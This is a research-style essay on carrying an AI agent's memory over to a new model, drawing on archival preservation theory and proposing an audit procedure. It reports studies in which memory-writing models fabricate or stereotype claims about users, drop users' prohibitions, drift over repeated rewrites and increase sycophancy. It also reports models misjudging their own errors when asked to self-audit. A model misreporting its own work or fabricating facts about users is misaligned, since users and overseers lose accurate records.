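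Since the histories are not equivalent, at least one question has different answers for R₁ and R₂. The reader receives the same question and the same memory in both cases, so it has no basis for answering differently. Any answer that is right for one history is wrong for the other. Answering at random does not help, because if the two histories are equally likely, the reader will still be right at most half the time on average.

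*MIGRO* illustrates this with a project budget. A user sets the budget at 17 in version 1, then revises it to 18 and later to 19. If the memory keeps only the last value, it is identical to the memory of a second user whose budget began at 12 and ended at 19. No reader, however capable, can then guarantee the right version 1 budget for both users. A reader that knows how budgets usually change might guess well, but it couldn't use the memory to check the guess.

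Whether the loss matters depends on the family of questions. If people only ever ask about the latest budget, the two users' histories are equivalent and the overwriting is harmless. Adding the question about version 1 makes the histories distinguishable. Adding questions can separate histories that were equivalent, but it can never make distinguishable histories equivalent. A memory that was sufficient for every question people asked model A may therefore be insufficient when they give model B new kinds of work.

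Each row of the table adds a kind of question to the family, such as "Did she say this, or did a model infer it?" A property is significant for a family if changing that property alone would change at least one answer. The tolerances relax this definition slightly by accepting answers that are close enough instead of identical.

Model A's entry merged histories in this way. It could equally have come from a user who had resigned, told everyone and asked the assistant to be tactful in general. A draft for colleagues could mention that user's departure, but not the departure of the user in the example, so model B could not guarantee the right answer from the entry alone. But the proposition applies only to a reader with no other information, and model B could still have found the right answer by consulting the source record or asking her.

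Merging histories helps the principal when they ask for a fact to be deleted. To honour the request, the system has to merge histories deliberately, so that the store looks the same as if it had never contained the fact. Then no later model, however capable, can recover the fact from the store.

The formal account is limited because it assumes that the history determines one answer to each question. That assumption works for the value of a budget, but less well for "Would she mind if a recruiter knew?", which her remark does not settle. An agent must make many such decisions, and two histories that agree on every factual question may still differ in tone in ways that would lead a careful assistant to act differently.

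### Significance depends on who asks

*InSPECT Project Final Report* (Grace, Knight and Montague, 2018) reports that people in digital preservation widely agreed that significant properties were important but had reached no consensus on what was significant. Dappert and Farquhar explain that a general answer is hard to find because the people who produce, keep and use a file attribute significance to its properties in a particular context. Whether a file's colours are essential, for example, depends on those people and that context.

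Geoffrey Yeo takes the criticism further in *Nothing Is the Same as Something Else* (2010). He objects that listing properties means assuming that "aspects of experience can be definitively fixed and formally codified", and that it leaves little room for subjectivity. Among other things, he criticizes InSPECT's finding that an archive must preserve 28 properties of emails. He suspects that such lists appeal to archivists because they make a choice look objective. Becker discusses Yeo's paper at length in *Metaphors We Work By*.

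Becker replies that Yeo's criticism treats two different practices as one. InSPECT did aim for catalogues that would hold across many organisations, but in preservation planning an archive specifies properties for one set of objects after studying the people concerned with them. On Becker's account, a list of significant properties records what those people have agreed to accept as an authentic reproduction. Like software requirements, the list can be precise without being true for everyone.

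This reply works for agent memory if the developer treats the table as a proposal for one kind of use. An assistant that handles a person's correspondence needs the row on audience, while an agent that maintains a public code repository may rarely need it but will depend heavily on revisions. Yeo's point still rules out a universal standard for certifying that any memory has been faithfully migrated without knowing what its principal uses it for.

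### Unknown future uses

A list can include only the uses its makers think of. The archives group of the Open Preservation Foundation spent six years applying InSPECT's procedure to spreadsheets, and the blog post *On The Significant Properties of Spreadsheets* critically reviews the result. The group identified 334 properties, and stakeholders judged 105 of them significant. But the group consulted only public-sector employees, although researchers, journalists and members of the public also use national archives. It also skipped the step of recording what people do with spreadsheets, because the task was too large.

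The long list was still too coarse in places. For example, it included "Date and Time Functions" as a property. The review points out that a conversion could change a formula for the day of the week into one for the year and still pass, since both are date functions. Low (2011), in *A literature review*, reports a related complaint from the preservation specialist Kevin Bradley that people who try to define significant properties either write descriptions too broad to guide a choice or include everything.

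The formal result supports this objection because a larger set of questions can always distinguish more histories, so no summary that discards anything is safe for every future question. The spreadsheet review recommends keeping the original files and deriving other versions for particular uses. The equivalent here is to keep the source record. The table then only has to specify what the working memory must contain for the agent to act properly without consulting the source record each time.

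The table also benefits from listing mostly qualifications rather than topics. Nobody can predict whether a later model will need information about the user's career, her health or her taste in music. For a memory on any topic, the model will need information on whether she said it, when, and whether it is still true. New uses are therefore less likely to reveal gaps in the table than in a list of spreadsheet functions, though the table may still omit something that matters.

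### Whether a formal list is needed

Andrew Jackson, in the draft notes *Significant Properties And Authentic Transformations*, doubts that archivists should decide what is significant, and he thinks formal lists are very difficult and unnecessary. To compare a file in format A with its conversion in format B, an archivist using such a list has to describe both in a third vocabulary. Jackson argues that a vocabulary detailed enough to capture everything important amounts to another file format, which someone has to design and maintain.

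He prefers to compare the two versions directly. Describing every font in a complex document would mean rewriting much of the PDF standard in plain English, but checking whether the font sizes changed between versions is quite feasible. He suggests that archivists specify what must not be lost instead of listing everything they must keep.

The tests in the table compare each memory entry with its source instead of scoring it in isolation. Checking whether "might" has become "will" is simpler and gives a clearer result than asking a model to rate every entry's certainty from one to five before and after the move and comparing the scores. Those ratings would need a definition of each level, and two models might apply the definitions differently.

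But someone who compares two versions of a memory side by side will find hundreds of differences in wording, and has to know which ones matter. A statement of what must not be lost can guide them, though that is also a list, just a shorter one. Jackson himself allows for a few "tell-tale" measurements, such as a page number, that would reveal a range of failures. Developers could count the prohibitions in a memory before and after the move in the same way. If the count falls from twelve to nine, they know to check the prohibitions.

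Jackson also argues that a performance is a process and that a list of static properties cannot fully describe it. Giaretta and colleagues similarly regard the preservation of chosen properties as necessary but not sufficient for verifying that an irreversible conversion has kept the information. An entry could therefore pass all nine tests and still lead model B to act badly, but a failed test identifies a defect that the developer can repair before model B reads the entry.

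### Who should choose the properties

By default, the writing model decides what must survive, because it treats whatever it omits when condensing a conversation as insignificant. This works poorly for prohibitions, which Salle and colleagues found especially likely to disappear from summaries. A model can still help by marking entries that seem to contain a condition or a restricted audience. But it should not be able to waive a test, because the test must also check the model's own selection.

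Developers have to set the general rules, since the same tests must run on the stores of many users. Their choices will depend partly on cost. *Deciding factors* (Knight, 2008) lists the available tools, money and legal rights among the influences on what an institution treats as significant. Counting entries is easy, but a person or another model has to read the text to check whether a restriction on audience has survived. A developer with a small budget may be tempted to conclude that the properties that are easy to measure are the ones that matter.

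Montague and Nicchiarelli report that a European working group gave some of the authority over significance to an object's creator, who knows what it was meant to convey, and some to its user, who has to interpret it. The principal is partly creator and partly user, because she made the original statements and also depends on the agent's use of them. But she may not know in advance which details will matter, and few people would want to set nine tolerances for every entry.

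The Danish National Archives ran into this problem in its interviews for the spreadsheet study. Going through each property took a lot of time and expertise, and the interviewers learned more by asking people what they wanted to be able to do with the data. Similarly, before an upgrade, an assistant could ask its user whether there is anything that certain people should not hear about, and apply the answer to the relevant entries.

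The developer could reasonably set a minimum for every migration, which the principal could then make stricter. She could also relax the rows that affect only her own convenience, for instance by dropping old budgets. When the principal is an organisation, its members may want different things. An employee may ask the agent to forget a remark that the compliance department has a duty to keep. Before the migration begins, the organisation has to settle who may decide, or the outcome will depend on what the writing model happens to keep.

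## Checking the old memory for what its author added or changed

Comparing the new memory with the old one cannot reveal mistakes that were already in the old one, so a developer should check the old memory against the original conversations before the migration, while those conversations are still available.

The model that writes a memory usually decides alone what to record and how to word it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar figure, 5% of 7,051 memory updates.

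### How a writer's interpretation enters a memory

The simplest change is an omission. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) counts a missing detail as an omission only if a later assistant would probably give a wrong answer without it. *HaluMem* (2025) used a similar standard and found frequent omissions when it tested memory systems on long conversations with 20 simulated users. Mem0, a widely used system that extracts short plain-text notes, stored 43% of the facts it should have, and the best system, MemOS, stored 74%. When the researchers added irrelevant dialogue, Mem0's share fell to 3%. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) also found that Mem0 writes fewer and less informative entries as sessions grow longer.

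Storing more does not solve the problem. The simulated assistants in *HaluMem* sometimes mentioned a false detail that the user never confirmed. MemOS stored 55% of these details. Memobase ignored more of them than any other system, but it also missed 85% of the facts it should have kept.

A writer may also fill a gap with whatever is typical of a group. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gives an example in which a model told only that a user is a software engineer adds that the user's apartment is modern and functional.

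Merging true facts can produce a false statement. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found an entry recording that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. In the conversations, Tim was learning the violin, but the four months referred to the piano.

A statement's qualifications are easy to lose because the sentence still reads well without them. *DyadMem* (2026) guards against this with rules for writers. Advice must keep the condition under which it applies, "plans to" must stay distinct from "has done", and an opinion must keep "the user thinks" in front of it, so that a user's hope that a diet is working isn't recorded as fact.

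A change in emphasis is harder to spot, because every word of an entry can be true. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes on chats in which a user made a passing remark while discussing something else, such as organising a garage. The notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% when the chat did not contain the remark. The aside therefore became one of the few things the assistant knew about the person. The effect on later answers was weaker. Only one of the five models, DeepSeek, clearly left out more of the information the user needed for a decision than it did after the same chat without the remark.

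### How far models go beyond the evidence

Sun and colleagues built the benchmark MirageBench to measure over-inference, or making claims about a person that the available evidence does not support. Each of its 150 fictional personas has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three facts in the persona's own words. One persona, for instance, works at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then writes a dating profile, a weekend itinerary and a letter of recommendation for the persona, suggests a birthday gift, describes the persona's home and guesses what causes them the most stress.

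A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge. It extracted 143,616 claims about the personas from the responses of 12 models and sorted them into four classes. Grounded claims restate the three facts, and reasonable claims extend them by one common-sense step. Stereotyped claims rely on what is typical of a group, and fabricated claims have no basis in the facts. The over-inference rate is

OI = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims.

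The over-inference rate ranged from 35% to 49% across the 12 models, with a mean of 41.6%. Fabrication made up 31.1 percentage points of that mean and stereotyping 10.5. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on whether a claim was over-inferred in 95% of cases.

The rate was 44.8% for personas who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for those who defied one, such as a kindergarten teacher who lifts weights. All 12 models showed this gap. The judge ignored the hidden profile when assigning these labels, so the models must have been responding to the three facts. A memory about someone who seems typical of their profession deserves at least as close a check as one about someone unusual.

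These rates describe text that models wrote for a task, and some of the tasks practically require invention. A job, a hobby and a cat don't provide enough information to describe someone's apartment, and models over-inferred 58% of their claims in that task. The rate was 27% for the birthday gift, where they could use the persona's stated interests. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. Writing a memory entry is closer to listing inferences than to composing a dating profile, so the rate for stored memory may well be lower than the headline figure. The invented details still matter if the memory system later reads the dating profile as evidence about the user, and *HaluMem* shows that systems do store an assistant's own remarks.

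### Whether a model can audit itself

The easiest audit would be to ask the model that wrote the memory which of its claims lack support. Sun and colleagues had each model classify the claims in its own responses, then compared the totals with the judge's. Across the 12 models, those that flagged less over-inference in their own work tended to commit more of it. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims, while the judge flagged 48.7%, the judge's highest figure for any model. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its claims, while the judge flagged 43.1%.

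The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the two measures may be unrelated. Either way, these self-reports are a poor guide to which model's memory is cleaner. Sun and colleagues suspect the totals mostly reflect how strictly each model labels things.

Self-audit worked better within a single model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's own audit could pick out the responses that the judge had placed in the worse half of that model's responses. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the audit gives a randomly chosen response from the worse half a higher score than one from the better half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 across the 12 models, and nine reached at least 0.75. A developer can use model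 A's doubts about its own entries to decide which to check first, but should not take a low number of doubts as a sign that the store is sound.

### What ends up in the store

Sun and colleagues tested stored memory only in a pilot with two personas. Each model updated a profile after every new message over eight rounds. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15. The growth alone proves little, because the new messages would have justified some new inferences and the models had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a message directly contradicted them. But Sun and colleagues also saw no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message had contradicted it. This is more worrying than the growth, because the instructions allowed such corrections.

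Entries from actual ChatGPT accounts look considerably better. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 2,050 of them against each user's history. It rated 77% as stating or paraphrasing what the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none. One weakly supported entry, "User likes Nirvana", came from the request "Give me bands like Nirvana". That is a sensible guess, but the user had not said it. Some ratings were too low because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

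The result may also be too favourable because the history given to the judge included ChatGPT's earlier memory entries, so an old guess could count as evidence for a new entry that repeated it. The effect was probably modest, since the mean rating fell only from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5 when the judge saw the current conversation alone. The study measured only whether entries had support, not how much ChatGPT had failed to record.

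### Checking entries against the wider history

Some memory systems attach citations to each entry, pointing to the passages its writer used. Liu and Zhao found that auditing an entry against its citations alone misleads in both directions. They took 400 unedited entries, half from conversations in a collection called LoCoMo and half from *HaluMem*. Models judged each entry twice, first against only its citations and then against the citations plus up to 12 more passages from a keyword search of the history. Liu and Zhao excluded everything that came after the entry and did not count other memory entries as independent evidence.

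| | LoCoMo | HaluMem |
|---|---|---|
| Entries whose citations were insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those entries that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All entries with support in their citations | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All entries with support in the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

An auditor who relied on citations would have rejected many sound entries. But about a fifth of all entries still lacked support after the wider search. Citations can also make a bad entry look sound. For example, Tim's violin entry passed when the judges saw only the cited passages and failed when they saw more of the history.

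Another entry concerned Sharon Brown, one of the simulated users in *HaluMem*. In the conversations, she hopes to start a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her social network as supportive. The entry recorded that she was building the academy and that her network was helping her do it. The writer had presented a hope as work already under way and connected two facts that the history kept separate.

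Liu and Zhao then tested whether a model could keep unsupported entries out of memory. They had three open-weight models check the 391 entries whose status they had been able to settle, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. Depending on the model and the method, the verifiers admitted between 59% and just under 90% of the unsupported entries. When the verifiers could see the wider history, they accepted far more of the supported entries whose citations were incomplete. Gemma's acceptance rate for these rose from 58.0% to 95.5%. But Gemma also accepted more of the unsupported entries, 76.9% instead of 66.7%, and so did Llama.

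A controlled experiment by Liu and Zhao suggests why. They constructed false entries whose parts each had plausible support in a different conversation in the history. The third verifier, Qwen, caught only 8.6% of these when it judged each entry as a whole. When they replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant text of the same length, acceptance of the false entries fell from between 65% and 88%, depending on the method, to 10% or less. The amount of text was therefore not the problem, and the verifier appears to have accepted false connections because the things they connected were true.

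Models supplied most of the reference labels behind these figures, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample. The verifiers had between 30 and 70 billion parameters, and a larger model might catch more.

### Drift over repeated rewriting

An entry that was accurate when model A wrote it may have changed since, because many systems periodically merge and reword their notes. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated consolidation and counted two kinds of drift, in when an event is supposed to have happened and in its status (planned, uncertain or complete).

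| | At first extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma: timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma: event status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen: timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen: event status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive because the writers' settings, the number of citations and the set of entries also changed between rounds, so the table does not show how much of the drift came from rewriting alone. The drift is still a good reason to check old, much-rewritten entries first, and to compare them with the conversations instead of with the previous version of the note. Repeated consolidation can also make a memory less useful for later tasks, which is a separate problem from accuracy.

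### One history, different writers

Much of this matters more because competent models can write different memories from the same source record, and a study at the music service Deezer suggests that people notice the difference. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash describe the musical taste of 64 employees from their listening histories. Each model wrote four profiles per person, one each for the last 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. The participants rated how well each profile matched them on a seven-point scale, without being told which profiles belonged to other people.

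Which model wrote the profile had a statistically significant effect on the ratings (p = 0.006), but whether the profile was based on a month or a year of listening did not (p = 0.19). The model's effect was small, though, and the reported statistics imply that it explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. A high rating also shows that people recognised themselves in the profile, not necessarily that it was accurate, and the ratings were only weakly related to how well the profiles worked for recommending music.

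The profiles differ more clearly than the averages. One participant's 90-day list mixed electronic and Latin music with sleep music for dogs and a few relaxation tracks. Gemini wrote that the listener seemed to use music for relaxation, and the participant rated its profile 7 out of 7. DeepSeek's profile left relaxation out, while Llama's included it but gave an instrumental cover of a dance hit as an example of calming music. The participant rated both 4. Other participants complained that a profile omitted a favourite genre, inferred a preference from one heavily played song, or named tracks that do not exist.

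The model that writes a memory also affects later answers. In *Rosetta Memory* (2026), several models wrote memories from the same evidence, and one fixed model answered questions from each version. On one set of questions, the paper's measure of mismatch rose from 38.8 to 65.0 as the number of writers grew from two to seven. Some of that increase is expected because more writers have more chances to disagree. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) found that most readers answered more accurately from memories written by GPT-5.6 Luna than from those by two other models.

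Memory written by a stronger model still needs an audit. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) replaced a small Llama model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the memory writer and kept everything else the same. In a system that writes summaries, Sonnet preserved more of the details needed for arithmetic problems, raising the score for recovering them from 0.38 to 0.88. In a system that stores separate facts, Sonnet extracted more items, but the score fell from 0.25 to 0.12 and the number of invented figures per memory rose from 25.6 to 32.4. The experiment covered only 24 cases, but it suggests that an auditor should check how the old system wrote its memory as well as which model it used.

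### Sycophancy and bias

A memory can also do harm when it records the user accurately but leaves out what the assistant said. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied this through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of being correct. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. A model then answered a related question, given either the full conversation or only the memory that a commercial system had extracted from it. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any context but answered with the user's mistake when given the conversation or the memory.

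On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the full conversation, 18.1% with memory from Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On the science questions, it rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to extraction, which tends to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. With Zep, which retains some of the assistant's side, the rate on the moral questions was 24.8% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 15.7% when it had argued against it. With Mem0, the rate barely changed (43.7% and 42.1%). But when the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, presumably because the user's own messages now included the change of mind. The wording of the prompt that introduced the memories also affected the rate.

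One of the remedies they tried shows why an audit has to check who said what. They relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would extract both. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 20.3%, but the record became less accurate, because the new entries typically presented the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion of the user's. A prose summary that kept the two speakers apart was more accurate and reduced the rate to 12.8%.

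Prejudice in a conversation can have a similar afterlife. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 exchanges with an assistant and had another model rewrite up to 30% of the user's questions to include a biased story, such as blaming a setback on a particular group. Every 20 exchanges, the assistant scored people who differed only in a characteristic such as race, age or religion. The bias measure is the standard deviation of the average scores across groups,

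GBV = √[(1/K) Σ (s_k − s̄)²],

where s_k is the average score for group k, s̄ is the mean over all groups and K is the number of groups. An assistant that treats every group alike scores zero.

The measure tended to rise as biased stories accumulated in memory, mostly in open-weight models. With Mem0, it rose by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale for DeepSeek-V3.1 after 80 exchanges, but by only 0.72 for Claude Haiku 3. Ma and colleagues also injected one type of bias at a time and found that bias in other areas increased in 70% of the combinations they checked. Chance alone would produce an increase in about half of them, so the effect looks real but uneven. Stories about age often reduced other kinds of bias.

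The experimenters supplied all the prejudice in this study, so it does not show a writer inventing it. The study matters for migration because the models reacted so differently. A store full of a user's biased anecdotes may do little harm with one model and considerably more with the next.

Ma and colleagues had a second model inspect the memories and tag those that seemed biased. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was both assistant and inspector, this reduced the increase in bias by 43% to 55%, depending on the memory system. When the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B was the inspector, the increase with Mem0 was 11% larger than without inspection.

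### An audit procedure

These findings suggest a way to check a memory before it moves. The auditor, who may be a person or a model, takes each entry in turn:

1. Split the entry into the claims it needs in order to be true, including its dates, its level of certainty and any link between facts.
2. For each claim, search the conversations that came before the entry, beyond the passages it cites. Other memory entries do not count as evidence.
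3. Label each claim as stated, inferred or unsupported.

Liu and Zhao write O(m) for the set of claims that an entry m requires. The evidence E supports the entry only if it supports every claim o in O(m). Sharon Brown's entry fails this test because the evidence supports only half of its claims.

| Claim the entry needs | What the conversations contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She wants a sports academy | She aspires to establish one | Stated |
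| She is already building it | No mention of any work | Unsupported |
| Her social network is supportive | A description of it as supportive | Stated |
| The network supports the academy | Nothing that connects the two | Unsupported |

A claim is stated if the principal said it, even in different words. It is inferred if nobody said it but the conversations make it likely in one short step. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what a system has seen about someone and what it has concluded. In its example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She has stated that she wants the leave, but anything about her health, her job or her relationship with her manager is an inference.

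Whether a claim is inferred or unsupported will sometimes be a matter of judgement. Liu and Zhao found that their model annotators gave steadier answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether any passages establish the claim and whether any refute it, than when they chose a label directly. A fixed rule then turned the yes-or-no answers into a label. When Liu and Zhao reworded the instructions, agreement between the old and new answers was 0.81 to 0.91 for the separate questions and 0.69 to 0.78 for labels chosen directly. Under their rule for changes over time, if a user lived in Leeds in March and moved in June, the move updates the March entry but does not show that it was wrong.

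In the invented example, the auditor would label "User is leaving her firm" unsupported and "values discretion" a shaky inference. Neither label would reveal the worst fault, the missing instruction about drafts for colleagues, because splitting an entry into claims only tests what the entry contains. To find omissions, the auditor also has to go through the conversations for instructions, permissions, dates and corrections and check that each one has reached the store. For a long history, prohibitions are a sensible place to start because summaries often lose them.

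The labels then determine what to do with each claim. A stated claim can move as it is. An inferred claim can move if the store marks it as a guess, so that the new model does not mistake it for something the user said. For an unsupported claim, the auditor should restore what the conversations do support, such as Sharon Brown's ambition, or ask the principal. Deleting the whole entry is risky. Liu and Zhao tested models on questions that depended on a particular memory. Compared with a correct entry, a distorted entry raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing a valid entry raised it by 93 to more than 99 points.

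### When checking rejects valid entries

Liu and Zhao found that adding more checks to make the audit stricter can backfire. They kept well-supported entries and their evidence the same, but asked the verifiers to confirm two or four additional claims, all of which were also true.

| Verifier | Accepted with no extra claims | Accepted with four extra true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.1% |
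| Llama | 97.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 2.6% |

Gemma's acceptance rate had already fallen to 12.1% with two extra claims. Even Qwen's confidence fell for nearly every entry, although few entries dropped below its acceptance threshold.

Splitting an entry too finely causes the opposite error, because the connections between facts disappear. In another test, Qwen caught 60.8% of unsupported connections when it judged each entry as a whole, but only 16.5% when it checked the facts one by one. Gemma's rate fell from 93.7% to zero. The table for Sharon Brown's entry therefore gives the link between her network and the academy its own row.

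An auditor should therefore check the claims that an entry needs, including its connections, and leave out incidental details. If an entry fails a check, the auditor should look at it again rather than reject it automatically. Because the three verifiers reacted so differently to the same change, a developer should first test the auditing model on a few dozen entries that the principal has already confirmed. If it rejects many of them, the developer needs fewer checks per entry or a different auditor.

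## Keeping the original record and limiting rewrites

An auditor can check a memory against the original conversations only if someone has kept them. Digital archives keep the original of a file alongside every converted copy. *Digital preservation strategies*, a workbook chapter for archivists who look after personal papers, recommends preserving the original bits of every item indefinitely. Archivists can then return to the originals when better conversion methods appear, keep files that nobody can read yet, and always have one version that no treatment has damaged. CLOCKSS, an archive of online scholarly publications, also keeps the original if it has to convert an obsolete format to republish something.

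The original is still needed even when the converter is good. According to CAMiLEON's *Migration*, a discussion paper from a preservation project at Michigan and Leeds, the only way to guarantee that a conversion has lost nothing is to convert the result back and recover the original exactly. Archives can sometimes do this. *Assessing Actions* describes how the UK's National Archives repaired small errors that faulty software had left in image files. The archive also stored a patch, a file recording the differences, so that an archivist could undo the repair and confirm that the restored file's checksum matched the one supplied with the originals.

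A developer can do the same for edits to a memory by storing the old wording of each entry. This doesn't work for distillation. A patch that turned "values discretion" back into the original conversation would have to contain most of that conversation, so keeping the conversation is simpler.

The original also matters more here because distilling a conversation means interpreting it. A faulty file converter tends to make the same mistake in every file, so once somebody finds it they can often correct the whole collection. A model that misreads people may make a different mistake in each entry, and nothing in the finished note shows it. Developers can't rely on a more capable model to prevent this, since in the small experiment in *Reclaim Evaluation* a more capable model invented more figures when it extracted separate facts. A later model can interpret the conversations afresh if they have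 been kept, but otherwise it can only reword what the first model concluded.

### What repeated rewriting does

The rule would matter less if models could rewrite their notes without harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, under conditions that favoured the models. Their main test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. GPT-5.4 then retried the same puzzles with access to the lessons. Because every solution was correct, bad source material could not explain any drop in its score.

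When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons in one pass over all the solutions, it solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, which the paper calls streaming, it was down to 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. Its accuracy had fallen from 100% to about 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results in the body show that it is the accuracy.)

Over ten repeats of the experiment, the model averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one pass and 55.8% with streamed lessons. The gap between the two methods shrank from 42 points to 14, which is still about four times its standard error. Writing everything at once also lowered the score from its starting 100%, but that baseline was inflated because the model had already solved those puzzles. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of streaming, so a loss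 of 20 points is probably the fairer estimate.

Without memory, GPT-5.4 had solved each of the 33 puzzles in at least half of its attempts. With the tenth-round lessons, it failed 13 of them in all ten runs. Bad luck does not explain this, because a model with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle should fail ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also let four models manage their own notes through OpenCode, a coding agent, with freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries. They tested each model on 50 puzzles as its notes developed.

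| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below their starting scores, GLM 5.2 ended where it started, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its starting score. Some decline is likely when the peak is picked out afterwards, and each puzzle is worth two points. But declines of 10 to 22 points in all four models are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

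Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the length of the notes was not the cause. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with the tenth-round lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the prompt it found included instructions to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

### Three causes

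A streamed update can do harm in three ways: the model may lose information when it first summarises an example, its earlier notes may mislead it when it writes new ones, or it may damage good notes by rewording them. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by giving GPT-5.4 the same examples in the same order while restricting what it could see or change. They tested it on new puzzles from the same families, on which it scored 38.6% without memory.

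| What GPT-5.4 could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Reword existing notes freely | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no notes | 76.6% |

Rewording notes caused much of the loss in accuracy. When the model could still add and delete notes but not edit them, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 64.0%. Seeing earlier notes was about as harmful, since hiding them raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%. This effect depended on how often the model updated its notes. When it received eight examples at a time, hiding the old notes made the results slightly worse. Hiding them also produced nearly five times as many entries, which eventually overflowed the context window, so the method is useful for diagnosis but not for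 running a memory.

The evidence for loss at the first summary is weaker. Zhang and colleagues infer this loss from the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6%, but the 76.6% came from solutions written as code. Solutions written in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as the best notes, so the gap may have more to do with code than with summarising.

Deleting notes did no harm, and fewer, larger updates helped. With ordinary rewriting, accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0% when the model saw 32 examples at a time and 43.2% when it saw one at a time.

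These memories were lessons about how to do tasks, which have to generalise to new puzzles. The percentages do not carry over to a user's profile, which mostly has to preserve particulars. Some of the errors, such as merging two families of puzzles, have no close counterpart in a note about someone's diet, but others do. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting removed the conditions under which lessons applied, much as model A's note left out the audience for the user's instruction. Liu and Zhao found that dates and event status in personal memories drifted over repeated consolidation. Raw records were not always better, however. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one method of writing lessons and at most 70% with logs of past attempts.

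### How small losses add up

A simple calculation shows why the number of rewrites matters. Suppose that each rewrite keeps a given qualification, such as "might" or "not in front of colleagues", with probability p, and that each rewrite is independent of the others. The probability that the qualification survives n rewrites is

S(n) = pⁿ.

If a qualification has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, independent of the others, 81% of qualifications survive four rewrites and 60% survive ten. More than half are lost by the fourteenth. If an entry has three qualifications that survive independently of each other, all three survive ten rewrites only 21% of the time. A store that a model rewrites every night reaches ten rewrites in less than two weeks.

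The independence assumption doesn't account for how unevenly the losses fall. Suppose half of all qualifications always survive and the other, more fragile half survive each rewrite with probability 0.90, so the average for a single rewrite is still 0.95. After ten rewrites, 67% of all qualifications remain, which is more than the formula predicts, but only 35% of the fragile half do. Prohibitions may well belong to the fragile half, given how often Salle and colleagues found them missing from summaries.

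Losses also tend to happen together. A model shortening an entry may cut its date, hedge and intended audience at once, so a store can lose nothing in several rewrites and then lose a lot in one. One loss can also lead to another. After a rewrite changes "might leave" to "is leaving", the next model may be less likely to keep a warning about who should not hear of it.

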